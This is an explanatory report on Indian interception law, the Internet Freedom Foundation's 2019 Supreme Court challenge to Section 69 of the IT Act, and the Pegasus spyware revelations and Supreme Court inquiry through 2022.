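# The Internet Freedom Foundation on Pegasus spyware and Indian surveillance law

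## Interception law in India and the foundation's 2019 challenge to it

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) is a digital rights organisation in New Delhi. It grew out of SaveTheInternet.in, a net neutrality campaign, and launched on 15 August 2016. Wikipedia's *Internet Freedom Foundation* lists eight founders. One of them, the lawyer Apar Gupta, was executive director when the press freedom group CPJ (2021) interviewed him about the court case over Pegasus, the Israeli phone spyware. IFF brings court cases, files requests under the Right to Information Act, 2005 (RTI requests), and runs public campaigns, one of which produced a model privacy law in 2018. York's *When the Watchdogs Are Silenced* (2026) reports that Delhi Police asked X in November 2026 to take down material at 42 web addresses, including some of IFF's material.

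Indian law lets the state read a person's messages and files on the written order of a senior civil servant. Two statutes, from 1885 and 2000, have given it that power. In January 2019 IFF asked the Supreme Court to strike down the newer, wider one.

### The two powers

The older power is Section 5(2) of the Telegraph Act, 1885, a colonial statute that defines "telegraph" broadly enough to cover mobile phones. An official may order an interception only during a "public emergency" or "in the interest of public safety", and must also find it "necessary or expedient" for one of five ends: India's sovereignty and integrity, state security, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, or preventing incitement to an offence.

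The emergency-or-safety condition does limit interception. In *People's Union for Civil Liberties (PUCL) vs. The Union of India* (1996), the Supreme Court of India held that a public emergency is "a sudden condition or state of affairs affecting the people at large", and that its existence would be apparent to a reasonable person. *The Surveillance Law Landscape in India and the Impact of Puttaswamy* (Kakkar, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) describes a case decided on this condition. (One of the paper's eight authors, Vrinda Bhandari, was also on IFF's legal team.) The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the main federal investigating agency, had tapped a phone in a case about the bribery of a public servant, citing public safety. In 2019 the Bombay High Court found no danger to the public at large in the charge sheet, so it quashed the interception order and told the agency to destroy the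 intercepted messages.

Section 69 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 has no such condition. Its interception powers date from an amendment that Parliament passed after the 2008 terror attacks in Mumbai. The drafters clearly based Section 69 on Section 5(2), but the text on itlaw.in differs in several ways.

| | Section 5(2), Telegraph Act | Section 69, Information Technology Act |
|---|---|---|
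| Condition before the power arises | Public emergency or public safety | None |
| Standard | Necessary or expedient | Necessary or expedient |
| Grounds | The five ends listed above | Much the same five, plus the defence of India and the investigation of any offence |
| Material within reach | Messages sent or received by telegraph | Information passing through or stored in any computer resource |
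| What officials can order | Interception, blocking or disclosure | Interception, monitoring or decryption |
| Companies' duty to help | Mainly in telecom licences | In the statute, with up to seven years in prison for refusal |

"Investigation of any offence" is the largest addition. Because the phrase has no emergency or safety condition, it covers ordinary police work against a single suspect. The CBI's bribery tap failed under Section 5(2), but investigating bribery would have been a sufficient ground under Section 69. A mobile phone also counts as both a telegraph and a computer resource, so officials can intercept it under either statute, as Kakkar and colleagues note.

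The duty to decrypt has a limit. A company has to decrypt only what it encrypted itself, or what it holds the key to.

### From request to destruction

The Government of India's *Rule 419A of the Indian Telegraph Rules, 1951* (2007) set the procedure for telephone interception until new rules replaced it in December 2024. The government's *Rules under section 69(2) of the Information Technology Act, 2008* (2009), known as the 2009 Rules, prescribe nearly the same steps for Section 69.

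An agency such as the Narcotics Control Bureau needs an order from the Union Home Secretary, the senior civil servant in the Ministry of Home Affairs, to read a suspect's email. In a state, the equivalent official is the state's home secretary. The secretary must consider other ways of getting the information and may sign only if none is reasonable. The order must give reasons and identify the officer who will receive the material. In "unavoidable" circumstances, an authorised official of at least joint secretary rank can sign instead.

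Under an emergency route, the head or second most senior officer of a central agency can approve an interception when prior approval is not feasible, either because the area is remote or for "operational reasons". That officer must inform the Home Secretary within three working days. If the secretary has not confirmed the interception within seven working days, it must stop. Kakkar and colleagues point out that neither set of rules requires the agency to destroy what it has already collected.

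The bureau next sends the order to the email company, which must acknowledge it within two hours. Every fifteen days the company sends back a list of the orders it has received, so that the agency can confirm they are genuine. In *Amar Singh v. Union of India* (2011), a telecom company had acted on a falsified order, and the Supreme Court held that the mistakes in the document should have made the company suspicious.

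An interception order lasts up to 60 days and can be renewed to a maximum of 180. A copy goes to the review committee within seven working days. At the central level, the committee consists of the Cabinet Secretary, the law secretary and the telecommunications secretary. It has to meet only once every two months, so a 60-day order can expire before anyone reviews it. If the committee finds an order improper, it may set the order aside and have the copies of the intercepted messages destroyed.

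The committee checks slightly different things under the two regimes. Rule 419A directs it to Section 5(2), which contains the grounds for interception. The 2009 Rules direct it to Section 69(2), which deals with procedure, rather than Section 69(1), which contains the grounds. Read literally, the 2009 Rules limit the committee to checking whether officials followed the procedure.

Agencies must destroy their records every six months, except those they need for "functional requirements", which the rules do not define. Companies must destroy theirs within two months of the end of the interception. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (2024) amended the 2009 Rules so that the authority issuing the order must also destroy its records.

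No judge takes part at any stage, and nobody tells the target, then or afterwards. In the PUCL case the government defended this secrecy by arguing that warning the person on the line would defeat the purpose of the tap. People tend to find out only when prosecutors produce the material at trial, and even then proving the interception unlawful may not help the defence. Indian courts admit illegally obtained evidence unless a statute or the Constitution forbids it, though Kakkar and colleagues think later privacy rulings have weakened the basis for that rule.

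### PUCL and Puttaswamy

Most of these safeguards began as a court order. The People's Union for Civil Liberties (PUCL), a voluntary organisation, sued after a CBI report on the tapping of politicians' phones. The investigators had examined the records of MTNL, a state telephone company, which could produce no authorisation for four tapped numbers. In 133 cases, the tap had continued past its authorised period, which MTNL's general manager attributed to oral requests accepted in good faith. The investigators also found that 111 taps had run beyond 180 days without the government's permission. The government had made no rules against improper interception, although it had held the power to do so for over a century.

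A two-judge bench decided the case on 18 December 1996, though lawyers usually cite it as *PUCL* (1997), from the law reports. The judges held that telephone tapping infringes the rights to personal liberty and free expression unless it follows a just and fair procedure. They did not strike down Section 5(2), but they added the procedure it lacked. The home secretary had to sign each order, which lasted two months and could be extended to six months in total, and a committee had to review it. The government later put most of these requirements into Rule 419A and copied the scheme into the 2009 Rules.

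PUCL's counsel, Rajinder Sachar, had argued that only approval by a judge before a tap began could rule out arbitrary use. The Court declined to require this, saying it could not add such a rule "in the absence of any provision in the statute". It also recorded that counsel had not seriously challenged the validity of Section 5(2). The judges therefore did not have to decide whether leaving out judicial approval makes a statute unconstitutional, which is the question IFF's case raises.

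In *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine judges held that the Constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. Under the resulting proportionality test, a limit on privacy must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be proportionate to the need for it. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul, in a separate opinion, added that there must be procedural guarantees against abuse. In 2018 five judges applied the test to Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, and explained that necessity requires the state to choose, among equally effective measures, the one that restricts rights least. They also struck down a provision that let a joint secretary release people's Aadhaar information on national security grounds. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *India’s Expanding Surveillance Scheme Violates the Right to Privacy* treats that ruling as making judicial oversight a precondition for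 limiting privacy.

That is a generous reading of a judgment about one database. A strict test also does not guarantee a strict result. In the Aadhaar case, the majority upheld most of the scheme, while Justice D.Y. Chandrachud applied the same test and dissented. Kakkar and colleagues also cite a study of cases from 2004 to 2016 by the legal scholar Aparna Chandra, who found that the Supreme Court rarely asked whether the government had a less intrusive option.

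### The order of 20 December 2018

The dispute over Section 69 became public through a notification, signed by Union Home Secretary Rajiv Gauba, in which the Ministry of Home Affairs (2018) authorised ten agencies to intercept, monitor and decrypt "any information" in any computer resource. They were the Intelligence Bureau, the Narcotics Control Bureau, the Enforcement Directorate, the Central Board of Direct Taxes, the Directorate of Revenue Intelligence, the CBI, the National Investigation Agency, the foreign intelligence service RAW, the Delhi police commissioner and the Directorate of Signal Intelligence (for Jammu and Kashmir, the North-East and Assam only).

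Opposition parties accused the government of building a surveillance state. The government said in a statement the next day that the notification gave the agencies no new powers and that each case would still need approval (Business Standard, *New surveillance order akin to Telegraph Act, says Govt*). A ministry official said the ten agencies had been able to intercept electronic communications since 2011 (Udayavani, *No ‘blanket power’ to 10 agencies to intercept data*).

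This is mostly right as a statement about the law. The power comes from Section 69, and the rule that allows the ministry to authorise agencies dates from 2009. Rule 3 still forbids any interception without an order from the competent authority, normally the Home Secretary. Rule 24 leaves some doubt, because it penalises interception without authorisation under Rule 3 *or* Rule 4, and the December notification is a Rule 4 authorisation. But the government has consistently said that the agencies also need case-by-case approval.

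The claim about 2011 is weaker. According to The Leaflet's *Centre defends snooping notification in the Supreme Court*, the government conceded in a later affidavit that its operating procedure of May 2011 did not specify which agencies could use Section 69. At the time of the notification, The Wire's *Home Ministry Allows 10 Central Agencies to Engage in Electronic Interception* had likewise observed that the government seemed to be authorising specific agencies for the first time. In its defence, the government argued that the notification limited surveillance to ten agencies, The Hindu reported, whereas IFF said it had "essentially activated" an unconstitutional system. If agencies were already intercepting under the 2011 procedure, "activated" is too strong, but the notification certainly created a public, legally binding list.

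### The petition and the government's answer

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) and its chairman, Raman Jit Singh Chima, filed Writ Petition (Civil) 44 of 2019 under Article 32 of the Constitution, which lets people bring fundamental rights claims directly to the Supreme Court. The petition asked the Court to declare Section 69 and the 2009 Rules unconstitutional and to quash the December notification. IFF stated that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody had yet challenged the section and the rules themselves. It did not challenge Section 5(2) or Rule 419A. PUCL challenged those as well, in a separate petition that the Court took up later the same month, according to Countercurrents' *Supreme Court Admits PUCL PIL Challenging Surveillance Powers* (2019).

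The Court heard the petition on 14 January 2019 with four others, from M.L. Sharma, Amit Sahni, Mahua Moitra and Shreya Singhal. The bench consisted of Chief Justice Ranjan Gogoi, Justice Ashok Bhushan and Justice Kaul, whose opinion in *Puttaswamy* IFF had quoted. They issued notice, formally calling on the government to respond within six weeks. One Law Street reports that they declined to suspend the notification in the meantime, deferring that request until all the respondents had received notice. In an affidavit of 1 March, the Home Ministry asked the Court to dismiss the petitions, according to Business Standard's *Interception order passed keeping terrorism, legitimate state interest in mind*.

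IFF first had to address who could challenge a secret power, since almost nobody can prove that the state is watching them. It argued that the power does harm even when unused, because people who might be watched read and speak less freely. The petition supports this claim with Justice Subba Rao's dissent in *Kharak Singh*, a 1960s police surveillance case, rather than with measurements. He wrote of the psychological restraint that surveillance imposes, and the judges in *Puttaswamy* later approved his dissent. The 1996 case also helps IFF's claim to standing, since PUCL was itself an organisation suing in the public interest.

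IFF's most concrete argument compares the two statutes. IFF argued that reading someone's files and email is at least as invasive as listening to their calls, yet the law requires an emergency or a threat to public safety only for the calls. It called this difference "capricious and irrational", which is a ground for striking down a provision under Article 14's guarantee of equality. In its affidavit, the government cited terrorism, cross-border attacks, organised crime and drug cartels, and the need to gather intelligence on them quickly. Nobody disputes that these aims are legitimate, but a terrorist plot would meet a public safety condition anyway, so the threats do not explain why Parliament left the condition out.

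According to The Leaflet, the government's affidavit twice listed the purposes for which the agencies could intercept. Both lists ended with preventing incitement to an offence and omitted "investigation of any offence", the ground IFF objected to most strongly. The government was in effect defending a narrower power than the one in the statute.

IFF also attacked the words "necessary or expedient", since something can be expedient without being necessary. The government has a better reply here. According to ThePrint, it told the Court that agencies would intercept only when they could not get the information in other ways, and Rule 8 does require this. But Rule 8 is delegated legislation, which ministers can rewrite, and the official who applies it belongs to the government that wants the information.

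IFF probably overstated the breadth of Section 69 when it wrote that the section permits "perpetual, untargeted, and mass surveillance" under the pretext of investigating an offence. The 2009 Rules tie each order to a person, a class of persons or a particular subject, and cap it at 180 days. A "class of persons" could be very large, but Section 5(2) contains the same phrase, and the Court did not object to it in 1996. IFF had a stronger complaint that the statute leaves "defence of India" undefined.

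Executive officials authorise each interception and other executive officials review it. IFF's central argument was that the Constitution requires a judge to decide instead, and it gave three reasons. First, IFF said that only a court can weigh the state's aim against a person's rights and judge whether a milder measure would do. Second, interceptions are secret, and a person who does not know about one cannot challenge it in court, so the civil servant's decision is final in practice. Third, approving intrusions during a criminal investigation is traditionally a judge's job, as with search warrants.

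The appeal to tradition is the weakest of these arguments, because under Section 91 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, Indian police could demand documents, including call records, without asking a judge. The argument from secrecy is much harder to answer. In the PUCL case, the government argued that an aggrieved person could complain to it, but people can do that only if they know they were monitored. The bribery suspect who won in Bombay did so after the CBI had filed charges, and someone whom the state monitors but never prosecutes would not find out that way.

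*PUCL* is the obvious precedent against IFF. IFF described it as "a lenient view" from a time when the Court had no proportionality test for privacy, and argued that *Puttaswamy* had overtaken it. Kakkar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the necessity requirement. The present system fails that test if judicial approval protects rights better and serves the state's aims equally well, and they find that the government has never shown why a judge would hinder an investigation. The affidavit, as reported, gives no such explanation and relies on the Home Secretary's prior approval and the proposition that privacy is important but not absolute. The government could have argued, for instance, that judges would slow down urgent cases or might approve requests without scrutiny, and a court may yet find these arguments persuasive.

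No ruling on these arguments is known. Kakkar and colleagues listed the petition as pending in 2023, grouped with Sharma's. The government was still amending the 2009 Rules in February 2024, which implies that they were in force then. The petition's status in 2026 is uncertain.

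## The Pegasus revelations and the petitions the foundation supported, 2019 to October 2021

IFF's challenge to Section 69 had been pending for nine months when Indian newspapers reported that someone had used Pegasus against lawyers and activists. NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the spyware, says it sells only to governments. Pegasus can copy a phone's messages, emails, photos and passwords, track its location, and switch on its microphone and camera. Early versions worked only if the target clicked on a link. Later versions used a "zero-click" method, which needs no action from the phone's owner. *Writ Petition of Mandamus Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Singh and Shatakshi, 2021), from the case IFF later supported, dates this method to 2018. In 2019, Pegasus could infect a phone through a missed WhatsApp call.

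A phone tap captures only what passes along the line while it is running, and it cannot capture readable WhatsApp messages because they are encrypted from the sender's phone to the recipient's. Pegasus takes messages from the phone itself, after decryption, along with whatever the owner stored there before the attack. It can also record conversations in a room while nobody is using the phone. Its operator needs no help from a phone company, which would otherwise be the only party outside the government to see an interception order.

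### The WhatsApp attack

In April and May 2019, Pegasus operators used a flaw in WhatsApp to target more than 1,400 people around the world. In *State Governments need to step up on the Pegasus issue*, written for IFF, Jain and Garg (2021) report that there were 121 Indian targets, 20 of whom were hacked. WhatsApp alerted the Indian government in September, and the Indian Express broke the story on 30 October. The targets included Bela Bhatia, a lawyer and researcher in Chhattisgarh, and lawyers in the Bhima Koregaon case, a prosecution of activists that followed caste violence in Maharashtra in 2018.

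IFF responded the same day. In *Scary disclosures on use of NSO spyware in India*, Gupta called on the government to disclose whether anyone had used Pegasus in India and to name the law that allowed it, as he knew of none. He wanted Parliament to restrict interception to emergencies and put it under judicial control, and he offered IFF's help to anyone affected. In November, IFF asked the parliamentary committee on information technology to hear from the people targeted, as D'Cunha explained in *We ask the Committee on IT to let those targeted by Pegasus* (2019).

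The government neither confirmed nor denied that it had bought Pegasus. The Home Ministry answered an RTI request about this by saying that "no such information is available". When opposition members asked in Parliament in November, Ravi Shankar Prasad, then the IT minister, said that agencies carried out only authorised surveillance and followed a standard procedure.

IFF then turned to the states, asking the governments of Maharashtra and Chhattisgarh, where many of the victims lived, on 10 April 2020 to set up investigations. Neither government replied. In November IFF published a statement on "one year of inaction, delay and evasion".

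Meanwhile WhatsApp had sued NSO in California. NSO did not dispute that its spyware had been used to break into 1,400 devices, NDTV reported, but it claimed "derivative sovereign immunity". NSO argued that because foreign governments had deployed the software, the immunity that protects them from American courts should also protect NSO. On 23 December 2020 Access Now, IFF and six other organisations filed a brief asking a US appeals court to reject this claim (Access Now, 2020).

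The eight groups argued that a private company does not gain immunity by selling to governments. They noted that the UN's principles on business and human rights hold companies responsible for abuses they contribute to, including abuses by states, and that this responsibility would mean little if selling to a state brought immunity. They also said that many victims had no other way to seek redress. In India, a petitioner who had asked the Supreme Court for an investigation withdrew his case in December 2019, and no other was pending.

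Bhatia was the brief's Indian example. She had helped expose sexual violence by security forces in Chhattisgarh, and in 2016 police officers burned effigies of her and other activists. After Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, told her she was a Pegasus target, she restricted her activities and lived in fear of arrest on false charges. She believed the attack continued years of surveillance by the Indian government. That is plausible, but the brief does not identify the NSO customer that targeted her.

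### The leaked list

On 18 July 2021, 17 media organisations, including The Wire in India, began publishing an investigation called the Pegasus Project. Forbidden Stories, a non-profit in Paris, and Amnesty International had obtained a list of some 50,000 phone numbers, which the reporters believed NSO's clients had selected as potential targets. More than 1,000 of the numbers were Indian, and the reporters verified the users of over 300 of them, including ministers, opposition leaders, officials, scientists and more than 40 journalists. The list also included Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister who had to answer for the government in Parliament.

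A phone number's presence on the list does not prove that anyone attacked the phone. Amnesty examined 67 phones and found that 23 had been infected and 14 showed signs of an attempted infection. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the handset. Ten of the 37 phones found with traces of Pegasus by that point belonged to Indians. The real number of Indians targeted could be far higher, since hardly anyone on the list had their phone tested. Amnesty confirmed infections on the phones of five Indian journalists: Paranjoy Guha Thakurta, S.N.M. Abdi, Sushant Singh, and The Wire's founding editors Siddharth Varadarajan and M.K. Venu.

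The evidence about who was responsible was weaker. The reporters inferred from patterns in the list that ten governments, including India's, had selected targets. If NSO really sells only to governments, the buyer could not have been private, but a foreign state could still have been spying on Indians.

NSO said that the list had nothing to do with its customers' targets. It suggested that the numbers came from HLR lookups, a widely available service for checking whether a phone number is active and on which network. The Indian government said the allegations had "no concrete basis or truth", and Home Minister Amit Shah called the investigation a report by "disrupters" who did not want India to progress. The government also told the reporters that an earlier RTI response was enough to deny any association with Pegasus. The Wire noted that this was the 2019 reply, in which the Home Ministry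 had said only that it had no information.

More specific denials followed in August. The defence ministry denied any role, and two days later the IT ministry said it had allocated no budget for interception software, according to ThePrint's *Didn’t assign budget for snooping software, says MeitY*. But most of the ten agencies authorised under Section 69 answer to other ministries.

### IFF's response in July 2021

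In a statement published on 19 July, IFF called the government's response insufficient, repeated that no Indian law permits hacking, and promised to look for victims and help them go to court (*IFF's Statement on Hacking Revelations made by the Pegasus Project*, Mainstream, 2021).

On 23 July, IFF sent the parliamentary IT committee questions for the home, IT and communications ministries (Internet Freedom Foundation, *Dear Standing Committee, We Have Some Questions on Pegasus*, 2021). The committee was due to meet on 28 July, but the meeting never formally opened because eleven members from the ruling BJP attended but refused to sign the attendance register. That left nine members on record, one short of the quorum.

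On 27 July IFF wrote to Maharashtra and Chhattisgarh again. This time it asked each state for a committee that would work openly and to a deadline, hear victims and privacy experts, and encourage the police to open criminal cases.

Three days later IFF published a line-by-line check of Vaishnaw's (2021) statement to the lower house on 19 July, *Reported alleged use of Spyware Pegasus to compromise phone data*. Maktoob Media reprinted the check. The minister's best point was that the reporters themselves had said a number on the list did not prove snooping. IFF agreed, but said he had left out the forensic results in the same report, which showed that Pegasus had targeted ten phones.

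Vaishnaw also said that the 2019 WhatsApp reports "had no factual basis" and that all parties had denied them, including in the Supreme Court. IFF could find only one matching case, a dispute involving the Reserve Bank of India in which WhatsApp's lawyer, but no government official, had made such a denial. IFF could also have cited NSO's American filing, in which the company accepted that Pegasus was used on the 1,400 devices. Vaishnaw's predecessor had acknowledged in Parliament that the attack affected Indian users, according to the Supreme Court's order on the Pegasus petitions, *Manohar Lal Sharma versus Union of India and Ors*.

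Finally, Vaishnaw claimed that India's checks and balances made illegal surveillance impossible. IFF replied with two arguments from its 2019 petition, that the executive reviews its own orders and that secrecy prevents complaints. Both are good arguments. The allegation was also that someone had bypassed the legal procedure, which the existence of that procedure cannot disprove. But IFF overreached in two places. It wrote that surveillance is illegal "by its very nature", even when a law authorises it, whereas *Puttaswamy* allows limits on privacy that pass the proportionality test. It also said that surveillance orders under the Information Technology Act do not have to give reasons, although the 2009 Rules require every order to contain them.

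### The Singh and Shatakshi petition

Rupesh Kumar Singh is an independent journalist and activist in the eastern state of Jharkhand. He writes for Hindi magazines and news sites about the displacement of Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples, and about what he describes as the police's practice of falsely labelling them Maoist insurgents. He and his wife, the activist Ipsa Shatakshi, learned from The Wire on 18 July that their numbers were on the list. Singh believes the numbers were listed because of his reporting on Motilal Baskey, a porter whom, he says, the authorities falsely accused of being a Maoist and killed.

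The couple filed their petition on 31 July with legal assistance from IFF, and the senior advocate Arvind Datar led their team. They asked the Court to declare the use of spyware such as Pegasus unconstitutional and to make the government disclose any orders or investigations about its use on them. They also wanted the government to protect citizens from such software, and they wanted judges to handle complaints about hacking and punish the officials responsible.

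The couple's main legal argument was that Indian law permits interception but not hacking. Section 43 of the Information Technology Act forbids anyone to enter a computer, copy its data or introduce a virus without the owner's permission, and Section 66 sets a penalty of up to three years in prison. A smartphone counts as a computer, and they argued that Pegasus meets the Act's definition of a virus. In their view, taking over a phone goes "much beyond" what Section 69 allows. If they are right, even a properly signed order from the Home Secretary could not make Pegasus lawful. The couple could therefore win without overturning Section 69, and they expressly left its validity to IFF's own case.

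This argument is weaker than IFF's statements suggest. Section 69 covers information stored in any computer resource, and hacking a phone is one way to reach the files on it. The owner's lack of permission does not settle the matter, since nobody consents to a wiretap either. The government could therefore argue that a valid order under Section 69 overrides the ban in Section 43. Use of the microphone and camera would be harder to justify, because a private conversation in a room is not information in a computer until the spyware records it. The government has not had to argue any of this, since it has never admitted using Pegasus.

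It is uncertain whether anyone hacked the couple's phones. They begin their petition by saying that Pegasus "infected, infiltrated, and hacked" the phones, but later say that the degree of hacking is unknown, and they list confirmed infections only for the five journalists above. The Wire, citing the legal news site LiveLaw, reported that Singh, Shatakshi, Guha Thakurta, Abdi and the journalist Prem Shankar Jha had gone to court stating that a forensic examination confirmed their phones had been hacked. But according to CPJ, Amnesty had found traces of hacking only on Guha Thakurta's and Abdi's phones. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2021) itself wrote in October that nobody had verified an attack on Singh's or Shatakshi's phone.

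The Court heard their case with eleven others. Guha Thakurta filed his own petition, and Abdi and Jha filed one together. The Quint also lists as petitioners the Editors Guild of India, the journalists N. Ram and Sashi Kumar, the opposition MP John Brittas and the lawyer M.L. Sharma, who had also petitioned against the 2018 notification.

### The government's limited affidavit

On 16 August the government filed what it called a "limited affidavit", in which an IT ministry official denied "any and all" of the allegations, said that the petitions rested on conjecture and unsubstantiated media reports, and referred the Court to Vaishnaw's statement. The official did not respond to the petitions point by point, citing a lack of time. The government offered to appoint a committee of experts to look into the matter.

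The judges said the next day that this was not enough and offered more time. The Solicitor General, the government's lawyer, replied that disclosing some of the facts might harm national security. The judges said they did not want sensitive information, and Kapil Sibal, counsel for some of the petitioners, said his clients would not press for it. On 13 September, after two more adjournments, the Solicitor General told the judges that the government would not file a detailed affidavit because terrorist groups could exploit the information. He also argued that every technology can be abused and that using such software is not unlawful in itself, given India's legal safeguards.

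The security argument has some merit, because suspects who know which tools an agency has can take precautions against them. But it does not justify withholding everything the judges wanted to know. Sibal pointed out that the government could at least have told them what it did after the 2019 attack. Another lawyer, Rakesh Dwivedi, said the matter would have ended if the government had stated under oath that it had not spied on his clients without authorisation. Such a statement would not have revealed whether the government owned Pegasus.

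### The order of 27 October 2021

Chief Justice N.V. Ramana and Justices Surya Kant and Hima Kohli said that every citizen has a right to privacy, not just journalists and activists. Following *Puttaswamy*, they allowed limits on that right for national security, but only when absolutely necessary and with safeguards in statute. They also said that spying on journalists reduces what the public can find out, because people who fear surveillance may censor themselves and sources may stop talking to reporters.

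The judges accepted that courts have a limited role in national security, but said that the state does not get "a free pass" whenever it raises the subject. To withhold information, a government has to explain on affidavit why disclosure would do harm, and the Indian government had offered only an "omnibus and vague denial". The judges therefore accepted that the petitioners had a *prima facie* case, meaning one strong enough to investigate, but did not find that the government had used Pegasus.

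The judges also criticized some petitioners for filing "half-baked petitions" based on a few newspaper reports. They were persuaded by later material, including Citizen Lab's reports, expert affidavits, and petitions from people who said they were victims.

Shyam Divan, counsel for one of the petitioners, had asked the Court to order the Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, to answer on affidavit. The judges refused, saying that after so many missed opportunities this would only cause delay. The refusal was odd because it let the state avoid justifying its secrecy under oath, which the judges had just held it must do. They also turned down the government's offer to appoint its own experts. Since the petitioners accused the central and state governments of taking part in the spying, a panel chosen by the government would break the rule that justice must "be seen to be done".

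The Court appointed a technical committee of three professors: Naveen Kumar Chaudhary of the National Forensic Sciences University, Prabaharan P. of Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, and Ashwin Gumaste of the Indian Institute of Technology, Bombay. A retired Supreme Court judge, R.V. Raveendran, would oversee them, with help from the cyber security expert Sundeep Oberoi and from Alok Joshi, a former head of the foreign intelligence service RAW. The judges said they had chosen the experts without relying on government agencies, but Joshi's career had been in the intelligence services, and RAW is one of the ten agencies authorised under Section 69.

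The Court asked the committee to find out:

- whether anyone had used Pegasus on the devices of Indian citizens, and who the victims were;
- what the central government had done after the 2019 reports;
- whether the central government, a state government or any of their agencies had acquired Pegasus for use against citizens;
- under what law or procedure any government agency had used it;
- whether any use by a private person or body in India was authorised.

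The fourth question included the couple's hacking argument, which the judges left undecided. They recorded a "broad consensus" that unauthorised surveillance for reasons other than national security would be illegal, but did not say whether spyware could be lawful when used for national security. The committee was also to recommend changes to surveillance law, stronger cyber security and a way for citizens to complain about illegal surveillance. It could take statements and call for any authority's records, and the Court directed the central and state governments to cooperate.

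IFF welcomed the judges' reasoning on privacy and national security and said it would assist the committee, but it was less sure about the committee itself. In January 2021 the Court had appointed another committee, on three disputed farm laws, and given it two months to report. IFF noted that more than nine months later, the judges had neither published that report nor considered it in open court. It hoped the Pegasus case would not suffer "death by Committee", a phrase it took from the constitutional scholar Gautam Bhatia. Unlike the farm laws committee, the Pegasus committee had no fixed deadline. The judges asked it to report "expeditiously", listed the case for eight weeks later, and did not say whether they would publish the report.

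## The Raveendran committee and its sealed report, October 2021 to 2026

Apar Gupta of IFF told CPJ that the committee's terms of reference were direct and gave it ample powers, but he thought the judges should have included people from civil society or digital rights experts who understood Pegasus. In *IFF's Statement on the Supreme Court Pegasus Committee*, published on 10 November 2021, IFF treated part of the factual dispute as settled, writing that Amnesty's tests had "definitively" shown Pegasus attacks on Indian phones. IFF overreached when it described all the verified Indian numbers on the leaked list as targeted.

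### The inquiry

The committee took depositions from thirteen alleged victims and experts, including the journalist Paranjoy Guha Thakurta, between 16 December 2021 and 2 February 2022, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Pegasus Spyware Probe*. In January it also invited anyone who suspected a Pegasus infection to come forward so that it could test their phones. It submitted an interim report in February. The Court then moved the deadline for the final report from 20 May to 20 June, and according to Supreme Court Observer the committee delivered it in late July.

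West Bengal's government had meanwhile appointed its own commission of inquiry. IFF sent it a submission in September 2021 on the need to question the relevant people in government, and Jain published the submission on IFF's site. The Supreme Court halted the state's inquiry in December.

The technical committee also asked IFF for help, sending Gupta a questionnaire on the legality of surveillance in India. IFF replied on 17 March 2022 with an analysis that called for comprehensive new legislation. *Our Response to the SC's Technical Committee on Pegasus* (2022) describes accountability for Pegasus as the first step towards that legislation. On 25 March the committee put 11 questions to the public, with answers due by 31 March, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Response to the Pegasus Questionnaire issued by the SC Technical Committee* (2022). Anyone replying had to upload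 a government photo ID. A user of IFF's forum worried that this would deter people, since India then had no data protection law covering the uploaded files.

### How investigators recognise Pegasus

On 7 February 2022 the committee emailed Amnesty a list of technical questions. The reply from Amnesty International (2022), dated 15 February, explains what a test can show about a phone and the limits of that evidence.

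Investigators mostly look for traces of Pegasus, because the spyware itself has usually gone. It can expire, its operator can remove it remotely, or it can disappear when the owner switches off the phone. Amnesty could not tell from a phone which had happened. A phone may therefore contain no working spyware even though someone read its owner's messages a year earlier.

The traces are either internet domains that Pegasus uses or files and running programs (processes) on the phone. Amnesty connected the domains to NSO through successive generations of servers. Some of the earliest servers used NSO's own corporate domains, including one for email. The next generation overlapped with those servers, and two of its domains reappeared among the 600 that Amnesty linked to the version operating from 2016 to 2018. Investigators can search a phone's text messages for links to these domains.

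Messages from 2018 and 2019 on the phone of the academic S.A.R. Geelani contained three of the Pegasus domains. Amnesty had published those domains in 2018, three years before it examined his phone. The evidence about Rona Wilson, an activist arrested in the Bhima Koregaon prosecution, came from a computer that the police seized in 2018 and whose hard drive they copied. Arsenal Consulting, a forensics firm, later found backups of Wilson's iPhone on the copy, with Pegasus links among the text messages.

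A zero-click attack leaves no such message, so investigators depend more on traces left by the running software. Amnesty learned to recognise Pegasus processes by finding them on phones that also contained known Pegasus domains. It used such traces to conclude that in 2018 Pegasus had repeatedly infected the phones of Guha Thakurta and Siddharth Varadarajan, founding editor of The Wire.

The committee asked whether another group could have built a clone of Pegasus. Amnesty replied, persuasively, that a rival would have needed the means to break into the phones and detailed knowledge of process names that nobody had yet published. Amnesty also argued that the vast majority of the infected Indian phones appeared on the leaked list, but this argument is weaker than it looks because the reporters had used the list to find phones to test.

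Identifying the customer is much harder. Pegasus sends its data through a chain of servers that hides the operator's location. Amnesty could still group victims attacked from the same email account, because NSO assigns each account to a single customer. One account appeared on the phones of the journalists Sushant Singh and M.K. Venu and of Prashant Kishor, an election strategist who had worked for an opposition party. Another account linked Kishor to Wilson and Geelani.

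This shows that one customer was interested in Wilson, Geelani and Kishor, but not who the customer was. Amnesty noted that many of the Indian targets had a history of trouble with the authorities, and that the attacks on Wilson came in the weeks and months before his arrest. An Indian agency is a more likely suspect than a foreign one for such targets. But the committee had asked whether Amnesty could identify a government on technical grounds alone, without "assumptions, deductions and inferences", and Amnesty did not claim it could.

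Amnesty also had no logs of traffic between infected phones and Pegasus servers, and it did not hold the leaked list. The committee had asked about IPDR data, the records that phone companies keep of their customers' internet connections. The committee had the power to demand records, so it was better placed than Amnesty to get them, but nobody outside the case knows whether it did.

### The hearing of 25 August 2022

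Chief Justice Ramana opened the reports in court on his second-last day in office. The Tribune described three parts: digital images of the phones, the technical committee's report, and a separate report by the overseeing judge, R.V. Raveendran. Ramana said the committee had examined 29 phones and found malware in five, but that this malware could not "be said to be Pegasus". He also said the government had not cooperated and had taken the same position before the committee as before the Court, according to The Leaflet's *Justice R.V. Raveendran committee found no conclusive proof of use of Pegasus* (2022).

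The judges told the government in 2021 to cooperate, but in their order after the hearing, as quoted by The Wire (2022), they did not mention the government's refusal or tell it to comply.

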